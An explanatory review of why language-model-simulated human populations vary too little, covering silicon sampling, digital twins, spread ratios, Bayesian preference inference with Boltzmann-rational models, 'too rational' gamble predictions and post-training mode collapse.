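# Too little variation in human behavior simulated by language models, and what it does to preference inference

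## Simulated populations and how preferences are inferred from choices

A simulated population is a set of answers that a language model produces to stand in for the answers of many people. Social scientists use simulated populations to try out surveys and experiments without recruiting anyone, and companies sell them as substitutes for human respondents. Preference inference uses a person's choices to infer what they want, as a program must do if it is to act on someone's behalf after watching a few of their choices. This requires a model of how people choose, and a language model that can answer as many different people seems to provide one ready-made. However, simulated people usually differ from one another less than real people do.

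### How a simulated population is made

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To answer a multiple-choice question, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, so the answer to the same question may be A on one run and B on the next.

The simplest simulated population exploits this directly: put one question to the model many times and count. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran each of their psychology studies about 1,000 times on GPT-3.5, a model from the company OpenAI. The main source of variation between runs was the random draw. A setting called the temperature, T, governs how random that draw is. If the model gives token i the score z_i, the probability of drawing it is

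p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

When a model samples between two answers whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer comes up 73% of the time at temperature T = 1, more than 99% at T = 0.2 and about 62% at T = 2. Changing the temperature makes the model's existing distribution more or less concentrated, but it adds no information about who would give the rarer answer.

Sampling is unnecessary when the options are few and the software exposes the model's probabilities. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) divide the model's probability for each valid answer by the sum over all valid answers. The results equal the shares that infinitely many runs would give. The sum also measures how much of the model's probability falls on answers that make sense in the experiment, so they reword a prompt until the sum is close to 1 before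 they look at any outcome.

Aher and colleagues also vary the participant. Their prompts describe what "Ms. Olson" did in an experiment, then change the surname and the title. This is a very thin persona, a persona being a description of a person in the prompt so that the model answers as that person. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, used thicker ones. For each of several thousand real participants in American surveys they wrote a first-person backstory giving such facts as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, and had the model GPT-3 continue the text. They named the method silicon sampling. The population's answer is an average over backstories:

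P(answer) = Σ P(answer | backstory) × P(backstory)

The second factor comes from a representative survey rather than from the model, whose training text over-represents some kinds of people. The survey corrects the mix of people but not the first factor. If the model gives the wrong spread of answers for 60-year-old conservative women, counting those women in the right proportion does not correct that spread.

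A digital twin is a simulated respondent that researchers build from one real person's earlier answers. The dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025), made for this purpose, holds over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) put a person's whole record into the prompt. The record is about 128,000 characters long and includes 279 personality questions, tests of cognitive ability and questions on economic preferences. They then asked the twin and the human the same new questions. For comparison, they ran a "demographics only" version with 14 background facts and an "empty persona" version, which uses the same prompt for everybody and so amounts to repeated sampling again.

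Researchers can also ask the model to state what share of people would choose each option, without simulating individuals. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares this method with reading the token probabilities and with having the model write a string of 30 letters, as if 30 respondents had answered one after another. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) uses stated distributions because its travelers pick among 300 airports, which made both repeated single choices and inspection of token probabilities infeasible. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, also uses stated distributions.

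The methods can disagree about the same question, and even when they agree, they provide different information. If a model states shares directly, such as "B: 30%", there are no individual respondents behind that 30% to ask what they would choose next. Each persona or twin is a separate respondent who can answer a second question. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores models both on whether they predict each person's behavior and on whether the predictions together match the human distribution. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

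### Underdispersion and the spread ratio

Suppose that 70% of real people choose A and 30% choose B, while in the simulated population 97% choose A and 3% choose B. A researcher who wanted to know only which option is more popular would notice nothing wrong, but the simulated answers vary less than the answers of the people they stand for. This is called underdispersion. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) uses the same word for models that flatten human diversity.

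If A is coded as 1 and B as 0, and a share p of answers is A, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p) and the standard deviation is its square root.

- Real people: √(0.7 × 0.3) = √0.21 = 0.458
- Simulated people: √(0.97 × 0.03) = √0.0291 = 0.171

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, here 0.171 / 0.458 = 0.37. A ratio below 1 means underdispersion. Peng and colleagues use this measure for digital twins. Some studies, such as *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), divide the variances instead, which gives 0.14 for the same example. Both figures describe the same gap, so comparing studies requires knowing which ratio each one reports.

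The spread ratio can miss large errors. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a simulation with those shares reversed has a spread ratio of exactly 1. With only two options, the shares determine the spread, so a simulation cannot be too narrow without also getting the shares wrong. Numerical answers can have the right average but too little spread. Suppose people asked to divide $10 with a stranger offer $4 on average with a standard deviation of $2, and simulated people offer $4 on average with a standard deviation of 50 cents. The spread ratio is 0.25, but someone who checks only the averages will miss the problem.

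### Two ways to get a 70/30 split

The 70/30 split among real people could arise in different ways. Each person might choose A with probability 0.7 whenever the question comes up, or 70% of people might always choose A and 30% always choose B. One round of answers would look the same in both cases.

Asking everyone the same question twice shows whether people differ in how likely they are to choose B. If everyone has a 0.3 probability of choosing B, and the first answer doesn't affect the second, a randomly chosen person chooses B both times with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If 30% of people always choose B and the rest never do, that probability is 0.30.

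What separates these populations is where the variation sits. Heterogeneity means lasting differences between people. Noise means variation in a person's answers that does not repeat when the question comes again. The law of total variance splits any population's variance into the two:

Var(answer) = E[Var(answer | person)] + Var(E[answer | person])

The first term is the average variance within a person, which is noise. The second is the variance of people's personal averages, which is heterogeneity. In the example they always add up to 0.21, but that total can be split between them in any proportion. The middle row below includes some of both.

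| Population | Noise | Heterogeneity | Chance of B twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses B with probability 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Half choose B with probability 0.1, half with probability 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 30% always choose B, the rest never | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In every row, the last column equals 0.09 plus the heterogeneity. If q is a person's probability of choosing B, the chance of two B choices is the average of q², which equals the square of the average of q (0.09) plus the variance of q (the heterogeneity). Asking each person twice therefore measures heterogeneity directly, provided the two answers are independent for any given person.

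Published data often omit this information. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the choices13k dataset of gambling decisions as its human benchmark. The dataset had at least 15 participants per problem, and each participant answered a problem five times. The comparison with a model uses one proportion per problem, which pools all of these answers. The proportion alone does not show whether different participants preferred different options or each participant's choices varied.

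Sampling repeatedly from one prompt is like asking one person the same question a thousand times. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes variation across runs of one model as noise around a single judgment, whereas variation across people reflects individual differences. A researcher could therefore raise the temperature until the spread ratio reached 1 and still have a simulated population with no heterogeneity. Personas and digital twins can in principle supply the second term of the equation, variation between people, because their prompts differ in lasting ways. Stated shares give only the total variation.

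### The modal answer and the normative answer

When a simulated population varies too little, its answers could cluster around either the modal answer or the normative answer. The modal answer is the one people give most often. The normative answer is the one that is correct according to logic, arithmetic or a theory of rational choice. The two are easy to confuse because they are the same on many questions.

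Gambles show the difference well. A common standard is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Human choices depart from this standard in a fourfold pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is improbable, and they do the opposite for losses.

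Suppose people choose between A, $98 for certain, and B, a 95% chance of $100. The gamble's expected value is $95, so both expected value and people's caution about likely gains favor A, and the modal answer is also the normative one. If the certain amount is $90 instead, expected value favors B. But many people will give up $5 of expected value to avoid the 5% chance of getting nothing. If 70% of people do so, A is still the modal answer, but B is the normative one.

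Only problems of the second kind, where the typical and correct answers differ, can show which one a model's simulated choices cluster on. If 97% of simulated people take the $98, the result doesn't distinguish the two, because that answer is both typical and correct. If 97% take the $90, the choices cluster on the typical answer, whereas 97% taking the gamble instead would mean they cluster on the answer that is correct by expected value.

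Whether a choice is normative depends on the theory used to judge it. Someone who values each additional dollar less than the last can take the $90 without making a mistake, under a theory that adds up personal values instead of dollars. Liu and colleagues use expected value as their standard of rational choice, and a claim that a model is "too rational" on gambles generally means that its choices are too close to that standard.

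### From choices back to preferences

Bayes' rule is the usual tool for reasoning from a choice to a preference:

p(preference | choice) ∝ p(choice | preference) × p(preference)

The middle factor, the likelihood, is the probability that a model of human behavior assigns to the observed choice, assuming the person has a given preference. The last factor, the prior, is what the learner believed before seeing the choice. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

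For the likelihood, most work on learning from human behavior uses the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options exponentially more often, with some error. With two options of value v(A) and v(B) it reads

p(A | v, β) = exp(β v(A)) / [exp(β v(A)) + exp(β v(B))]

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably people choose the option they value more. At β = 0 they choose each option equally often regardless of their values, and as β goes to infinity they always choose the better one. If A is worth one unit more than B, a person who chooses A 70% of the time has a β of 0.85, and one who chooses A 97% of the time has a β of 3.48. These figures depend on the scale of the values, because only the product of β and the difference in value enters the formula. Doubling all the values and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

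Suppose a learner thinks a person is equally likely to prefer A by one unit or B by one unit, and assumes β is 0.85. The person chooses A. This choice has probability 0.7 if the person prefers A and 0.3 if they prefer B, so the learner's probability that they prefer A rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A second choice of A raises it to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. If the third choice is B, it falls back to 0.7.

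When inferring a preference from a choice, the available options matter as much as the choice itself. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Jern and colleagues (2017) in which observers see someone pick one group of items from several and judge how much the person likes item X. If X was the only option, the likelihood of choosing it is 1 under every preference, so the observer learns nothing. Taking one candy, X, and leaving two others is strong evidence of liking X. With electric shocks in place of candies, the same pattern is weak evidence, since almost anyone would take one shock over two.

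Preferences can be inferred from sequences of actions in the same way. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, describe a player, Alice, with a silver trophy three steps to her south, a bronze one five steps south and a gold one two steps east. She walks four steps south. Their method multiplies the Boltzmann probabilities of each step. The first three steps fit silver and bronze about equally well, but the fourth takes her past the silver trophy, which would be a mistake if silver were her goal. Bronze becomes the likely goal if β is high enough to make such mistakes rare, whereas at β = 0 her steps would give no information about her goal.

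Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about behavior, and the choices alone cannot supply it. Someone who takes the certain $90 may dislike risk, or may want the most money on average but have slipped or misjudged how likely 95% is. In the extreme case, a person who wants B and always does the opposite of what serves them makes the same choices as a person who wants A and never errs, so ruling out the first reading requires something beyond the record of choices.

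Researchers often give this assumption little attention. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work commonly left β out of the formula, which fixes it at 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback, even though demonstrating a task can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better. They instead measure β by giving a person a known goal, recording what the person does to pursue it, and choosing the β that makes this behavior most probable.

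But even a well-measured β is a single number that describes only one kind of error. In the earlier choice between $90 and a 95% chance of $100, if the values in the formula are expected dollars, every β above 0 makes the gamble more popular, so no β can produce the 70% who take the $90. The modeler has to change the values or replace the formula, and then do it again for the next regularity in human behavior. Models that plan through a world, like the one for Alice, also need someone to write down the world's layout and rules before inference can start.

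That is the appeal of a language model. It takes a description of the situation in ordinary words and returns a probability for each option, and its training text comes from a great many people, whose habits and inconsistencies may have left their mark on it. If the prompt describes a person's preference ("she dislikes risk"), the returned probabilities can go straight into Bayes' rule as the likelihood. If the prompt leaves the preference out, the result is an average over preferences, the same kind of sum as in silicon sampling:

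p(choice) = Σ p(choice | preference) × p(preference)

A learner should account for noise in the likelihood and for differences in what people want in the prior. If it confuses the two, it will go wrong even with perfect numbers. Take extreme versions of the two 70/30 populations. If everyone prefers A and errs 30% of the time, the prior is entirely on A, the likelihood of a B is 0.3, and someone who chooses B still wants A. If instead 30% of people want B and nobody errs, the prior is 70/30, and someone who chooses B certainly wants B. When a language model supplies either the prior or the likelihood, the learner takes on the spread of the model's answers as well as the most probable one, and too narrow a spread will make the learner too sure of what people want.

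## The view that models expect people to be too rational

One explanation of underdispersion is that language models simulate people who reason better than real people do. Many problems have one correct answer and many wrong ones, so people who work the problem out agree with one another, while people who misjudge a probability, follow a hunch or stop calculating halfway give different answers. A simulated population that makes too few mistakes therefore varies too little. In the Boltzmann-rational model, this amounts to setting β too high.

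If this explanation is right, simulated people should also be correct where most real people are wrong. A model that only exaggerated common behavior would make the same mistakes as the majority.

### Predicting choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test, using 9,831 of the 13,006 problems in choices13k. They left out problems that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback. Each problem offers a choice between two "gambling machines" with listed payoffs and probabilities. The five models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

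The models did three tasks: predict which machine a person would choose, state what percentage of people would choose each, and choose a machine as if taking part. Claude 3 Opus did only the first task, because of the cost. Some prompts called for an immediate answer, and others called for step-by-step thinking before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives results for the first task.

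| Model | Correlation with higher expected value: immediate / reasoned | Correlation with human choices: immediate / reasoned | Squared error against human choices: immediate / reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 / 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.128 / 0.197 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.114 / 0.163 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – / 0.76 | – / 0.58 | – / 0.171 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.137 / 0.160 |
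| GPT-4o | 0.28 / 0.94 | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.199 / 0.164 |

People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the higher expected value. All five models had higher correlations when they reasoned first, and GPT-4o reached 0.94. The other two tasks gave similar results. When GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o reasoned and chose for themselves, their correlations with expected value were 0.91 and 0.93. When they stated percentages, both correlations were about 0.85.

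Two series of A/B choices that each split about evenly and have correlation r disagree on a share (1 − r)/2 of the problems. These correlations therefore imply that people's choices differ from the expected-value choice on 26% of problems, and GPT-4o's predictions on 3%. The squared errors that Liu and colleagues report for the same two comparisons, 0.258 and 0.028, match these shares, which suggests that they represented people by the majority's choice on each problem. If so, the majority chose the option with the lower expected value on about 2,500 problems, while GPT-4o predicted that choice on fewer than 300. Even if GPT-4o matched the majority on every problem where it predicted the lower-value option, it predicted the higher-value option on more than 2,200 problems where most people chose the other one.

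Two smaller runs support this reading. Liu and colleagues described the decision maker as a man or a woman in one of three age bands, and the reasoned predictions correlated with expected value at 0.96 or 0.97 for every group. They then asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey, as a less rational decision maker. The correlation with expected value fell to 0.87, while the correlation with people's actual choices rose to 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the human profiles.

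### How reasoning removed the spread

When the models answered immediately, Liu and colleagues mostly drew as many answers per problem as there had been human participants, from 15 to 33, at a temperature of 0.7. They planned to do the same when the models reasoned first. But in a check on 1,000 randomly chosen problems, repeated runs with reasoning on the same problem always ended in the same choice, so they drew only one answer per problem for the full experiment.

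When the model reasons before answering, every simulated person makes the same choice on a problem that divides real people 60/40, so the spread ratio is 0. This probably happens because the model calculates the two expected values in its reasoning, which makes one answer letter far more probable than the other. A temperature of 0.7 is then too low to produce the other letter.

In the table, GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human choices rose from 0.60 to 0.64 with reasoning, but its squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160. Squared error is the square of the gap between the predicted and actual shares choosing A, averaged over problems. If 60% of people choose A, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01, even though it doesn't identify the more popular machine. Correlation rewards the 100% prediction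 for getting the direction right and hardly penalizes it for overstating how many people choose A.

Both Llama models show the same rise in error. GPT-4o does not, because Liu and colleagues drew only one immediate answer per problem from it, so its predictions were all-or-nothing even without reasoning.

The penalty for unanimity is large. Let s be the standard deviation, across problems, of the share of people who choose A. For yes/no predictions that split evenly between A and B, and human shares that average about one half, the squared error is about

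0.25 + s² − r·s

GPT-4-Turbo's reasoned figures (r = 0.63, error = 0.16) are consistent with an s of about 0.22. Someone who answered "50%" to every problem would then have an error of s², or about 0.05, less than a third of the model's. That person would come closer to the actual shares without knowing anything about which gambles people like, because human choices on most of these problems are far from unanimous.

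Asking for percentages reduces the problem, since a percentage can fall between the extremes. The percentages GPT-4-Turbo gave with reasoning had an error of 0.120 and a correlation with human choices of 0.62, about the same as before. They still followed expected value more closely than people's choices do.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training text may be partly responsible. Writers and editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books, articles and blog posts, so the text shows people at their most careful. People also overestimate one another's rationality. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which Faro and Rottenstreich found that people predict others will choose closer to risk neutrality (judging gambles by expected value alone) than they themselves do. A model that learned from what people write about each other could pick up the same error. In a second experiment by Liu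 and colleagues, models inferred preferences from choices, and their judgments closely matched those of human observers.

### Earlier signs: perfect knowledge and "correct answers"

Aher and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in answers to factual questions. They simulated the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the median of many people's guesses is often close to the truth even though individual guesses vary widely. They asked simulated people with 1,500 different names ten general-knowledge questions, and stated in each prompt that the person could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. For five of the questions, they had answers from 52 people in a 2013 study.

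The table shows three of those five. Each cell gives the median and, in brackets, the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers.

| Question | Truth | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminum, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |

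Davinci is the largest GPT-3 model without post-training, the stage of training that makes a model follow instructions and give answers people rate highly. Text-davinci-003 is a post-trained successor. The interquartile range of its answers was 0 on all ten questions, as it was for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so at least half of each model's simulated people gave the same answer to each question. That answer was exactly right, except that GPT-4 rounded the speeds of sound and light. Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

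When asked the length of Mars's year in days, the median human guess was 365, the length of Earth's year, while the simulated people gave the correct answer, 687. Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training caused this distortion, because it grew from one post-trained version to the next, but OpenAI had not released the details needed to check this. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is. In the story, the child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and gets about 3,982 hours.

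These errors are about what people know, while the gambles test how people use numbers they are given. In both cases, the simulated person has the model's own ability.

Park and colleagues found nearly unanimous answers to questions of preference and judgment. They tried to repeat 14 psychology studies on the same GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, but could not analyze six of them as planned because the answers to a central question in each hardly varied. They called this the "correct answer" effect and defined it as at least 99% of runs giving the same answer, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

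One of the six fits the rationality view well. Participants imagine buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and can travel to a distant store where one of the two costs less. The saving is the same whichever item is discounted, so a consistent reasoner should make the same decision either way. But in Many Labs 2, the large replication project that supplied the human data, 49% would travel when the discount was on the cheap item and 32% when it was on the expensive one. All 1,040 runs of GPT-3.5 chose to travel, and reversing the order of the options changed almost nothing.

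Other cases fit this view badly. In every run, the model chose a kiss from a favorite film star over $50, both when the prize was certain and when there was a 1% chance of winning it. Rational choice theory also requires that consistency, since both prizes become less likely by the same factor. But when Park and colleagues listed the money first in the 1% version, the share choosing the kiss fell to 54%. Other unanimous answers flipped almost completely when the order changed. Park and colleagues stress that their questions have no correct answer, and that the label describes how uniformly the model responded. A simulated population can thus lose its variation on an answer that is not correct under any theory. The rival view, that models settle on one typical answer, starts from such cases.

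### Digital twins with few biases

The studies above gave the model little or no information about the person. Digital twins, which are built from detailed records of real people, can show whether more information makes simulated people less rational. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built twins of the 2,058 Americans in the Twin-2K-500 dataset and gave the twins 16 classic tests of biased judgment and a pricing study. The same Americans had already taken these tests, so the twins' biases can be compared with theirs.

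The clearest result comes from probability matching tasks, in which a person repeatedly predicts which of two events will occur, one more likely than the other. Always predicting the more likely event gets the most predictions right, but many people mix their predictions roughly in proportion to the odds. Of the human participants, 30% chose always to predict the more likely event. All the models' twins chose this too, so the spread ratio is 0.

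A vaccine scenario tests for omission bias, the tendency to accept a larger risk of harm from doing nothing over a smaller risk from acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. Among the twins, refusal ranged from 0.2% with Qwen 2.5 Max and Gemma-4-31B-it to 9.4% with DeepSeek V3.1, giving spread ratios of 0.09 to 0.59. The scenario cannot distinguish collapse toward the majority's answer from collapse toward the answer that minimizes risk, because accepting the vaccine is both.

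In a test of anchoring, people first see an arbitrary number and then estimate how many countries Africa has, and their estimates shift toward that number. The twins' estimates barely shifted. With three of the models, between 93% and nearly 100% of the twins gave the correct figure, 54. The hyper-accuracy distortion thus also appears in twins that had a real person's record in the prompt. Peng and colleagues also found hyper-rational twins in their comparison across 19 studies.

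Zhang and Ma report substantial underdispersion alongside this rationality. They regressed each twin's error on the human's answer and found a negative slope on every task, meaning that twins' answers tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. That slope equals the correlation between twin and human answers times the ratio of twin spread to human spread, minus 1. With a correlation of 0.3, about the upper end of what they found for most tasks, the slope would be −0.7 even if the twins' answers varied as much as the humans' did. Because the slope reflects both weak correlation and differences in spread, the direct comparison of variances is better evidence of underdispersion.

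The twins still tended to commit the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, people read a description of Linda that suggests she is a political activist, then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Zhang and Ma propose that biases persist where the wording makes the wrong answer sound typical, and disappear where the model can retrieve a fact or apply a rule.

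Models also differed a good deal. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced 5 of the 16 human effects and four others reproduced 6 or 7, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. Excessive rationality is evidently not a fixed property of language models. However, a model can reproduce an average effect without reproducing the spread of answers around it, so its twins could still be too much alike.

### Guessing what other players will guess

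Number-guessing games test expectations about other people more directly, because a player who misjudges the others loses. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to p times the average, with p often set at 2/3. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) uses a standard description of how far ahead players think. A level-0 player picks 50, and a level-k player picks the best reply to level k − 1:

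guess = 50 × pᵏ

With p = 2/3, a level 1 player guesses 33, a level 2 player guesses 22 and a level 3 player guesses 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own guess. But *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) notes that human guesses are typically far above 0. With more than two players, the best guess depends on what a player believes about the others. If a large group averages 36, the winning guess is about 24, and a player who guesses 5 has overestimated the others' reasoning.

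Economists at HSE University and the University of Lausanne found that language models expect people to be more rational than they are. They tested models from several companies, including Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and two sizes of GPT-4o, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often played "too smart" and lost against opponents who ranged from first-year students to experienced scientists.

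A model can also guess low because it recalls the textbook solution, without forecasting what its opponents will do. The two-player game helps distinguish recall from forecasting. In that game the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) reports that the models did not recognize this. A player who reasoned well and expected others to do the same would have recognized it. The models' low guesses in larger groups may therefore come partly from familiarity with a famous game.

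Not all models guess low, either. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025), simulated players reasoned at levels between 0 and 1, less deeply than human players in earlier experiments. These games provide the least consistent evidence for the rationality view.

### What counts as rational

Liu and colleagues measure rationality by expected value, but a person may have good reasons to depart from it. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the oldest example, the St. Petersburg game. In its usual form, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every extra toss. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + …), so the expected value is infinite. Yet people will pay only a modest sum to play, and few would call them foolish.

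Risk aversion of that kind does little to explain the human choices in choices13k, because the stakes were small. The prompts that Liu and colleagues adapted for the models mention a bonus of 10% of the winnings, so the earlier choice between a certain $90 and a 95% chance of $100 amounts to a choice between $9 and a 95% chance of $10. A person who values money by the logarithm of their total wealth, a common way to represent risk aversion, should take that gamble if they start with more than $3. Those who take the certain amount must be doing something else, such as giving extra weight to certainty or reacting to the displayed $90 rather than the $9 bonus.

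The wording of the prompts is a more serious difficulty. They describe the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received," so a model that answers with the higher expected value may only be following that description. The monkey result suggests that the wording does not fully explain the predictions, since they changed when the decision maker changed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested "thinking" models, which are trained to reason before they answer. Even without explicit instructions about the task, these models consistently maximized expected gains, took probabilities at face value, and showed little loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

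"Rational" can also describe groups. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) finds very high collective rationality in simulated societies, meaning that they cooperate more than human ones, and also finds them more homogeneous. This standard differs from maximizing one's own expected gain, because cooperating in a single encounter can cost the individual money. Both findings show reduced variation, but the simulated answers cluster around different behavior in each.

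### Noisy answers and artificial problems

On choices13k, the models were more rational than people only when they reasoned before answering. Their immediate answers correlated with expected value at between 0.18 and 0.41, below the human 0.48. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. Expected value fitted poorly, with a squared error of 0.161. Expected utility, which allows each extra dollar to add less value, reduced the error to 0.114. The best fit, at 0.098, was a mixture in which the model used the probabilities correctly most of the time and ignored them the rest of the time. The same kind of mixture fitted to human choices includes an S-shaped distortion of probabilities, so people show neither pattern in pure form.

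For quick answers, "too rational" is the wrong description, at least for these models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds a similar divide between conversational models and reasoning models. It fitted each model's choices with a four-parameter version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people distort values and probabilities. The theory predicted the reasoning models' choices considerably better than the conversational models' choices. The study also finds that most models have risk preferences and probability weighting comparable to those of people, which fits poorly with *Sparks of Rationality*. The disagreement about average tendencies is unresolved. But even a model that matches people's average tendencies can apply them so regularly that its simulated people all choose alike.

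Whether a model reasons before answering therefore matters more to this view than which company built it. Turning on reasoning to better predict what people will do may get the direction right more often but leave the minority out of the predictions entirely.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that gambles with stated odds are abstract and may not represent everyday decisions. The vaccine scenario shows the same tendency in a more realistic choice. An experiment by Aher and colleagues points the other way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Simulated responders from text-davinci-002 rarely accepted $0 or $1 and almost always accepted $5 or more, close to what people do. Experimenters have described people refusing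 unfair offers many times, so the training text probably contained this behavior. A model can evidently predict a departure from self-interest that is often described in writing, but the experiment doesn't show how it predicts the less well-known mistakes that make up much of the variation in choices13k.

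## The view that models settle on one typical answer

The rationality view does not explain why the people GPT-3.5 simulated all chose a film star's kiss over $50. The rival view is that simulated people mostly give whichever answer the model already considers most probable, right or wrong, and that post-training causes this. If so, a base model, which has not been post-trained, should give more varied answers.

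"Typical" here means most probable for the model. That answer is also the most common answer among people only if the model learned accurately from its training text what most people do.

### How post-training can sharpen a distribution

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these ratings to fit a reward, r(y), which scores any answer y, and then adjust the model so that its answers score highly. To keep the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, the training also penalizes distance from the base model. It maximizes

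E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives to answer y, and π(y) is the probability after post-training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from the post-trained model. It is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Writing out the averages and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

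−λ Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)) ]

Apart from a constant, this is −λ times the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/λ). A KL divergence is never below 0, so the maximum comes when the two match exactly:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this result and points out that every answer the base model could give keeps some probability. That rules out total collapse but still allows a minority answer to fall from 30% to 0.01%.

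Suppose the base model gives A 70% and B 30%, as people do. If both answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both and the 70/30 split survives. But if raters favor typical text, the reward contains an extra term, α·log π₀(y), on top of the answer's real merit, m(y). Since exp(α·log π₀(y)/λ) equals π₀(y) raised to the power α/λ, the result becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/λ) · exp(m(y)/λ)

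For answers of equal merit, only the power changes the odds. The base model's odds of A over B are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising them to the power 4.1 gives about 32 to 1, or a 97/3 split. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the same change looks like a rise in β from 0.85 to 3.48, as if people had become better at choosing what they value, even though the derivation doesn't require A to be the better option.

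Typicality bias isn't the only possible cause of this result. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into rewards, raters prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If λ is 0.1, a difference of 0.26 is enough to turn a 70/30 split into 97/3, and raters would produce that difference by preferring A in only 57% of comparisons. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when the penalty is weak, even the distribution that training aims for is concentrated on few answers. Both accounts predict that answers will cluster on whatever earns the most reward, which need not be the most typical answer.

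### Whether raters favor typical text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each answer was under a base model. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

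With α at 0.57, raters would prefer the 70% answer to an equally good 30% answer in about 62% of comparisons. This mild bias can sharpen the model considerably when the penalty is weak (small λ). The 70/30 split becomes 79/21 at λ = 1, 97/3 at λ = 0.18, and 99.7/0.3 at λ = 0.1.

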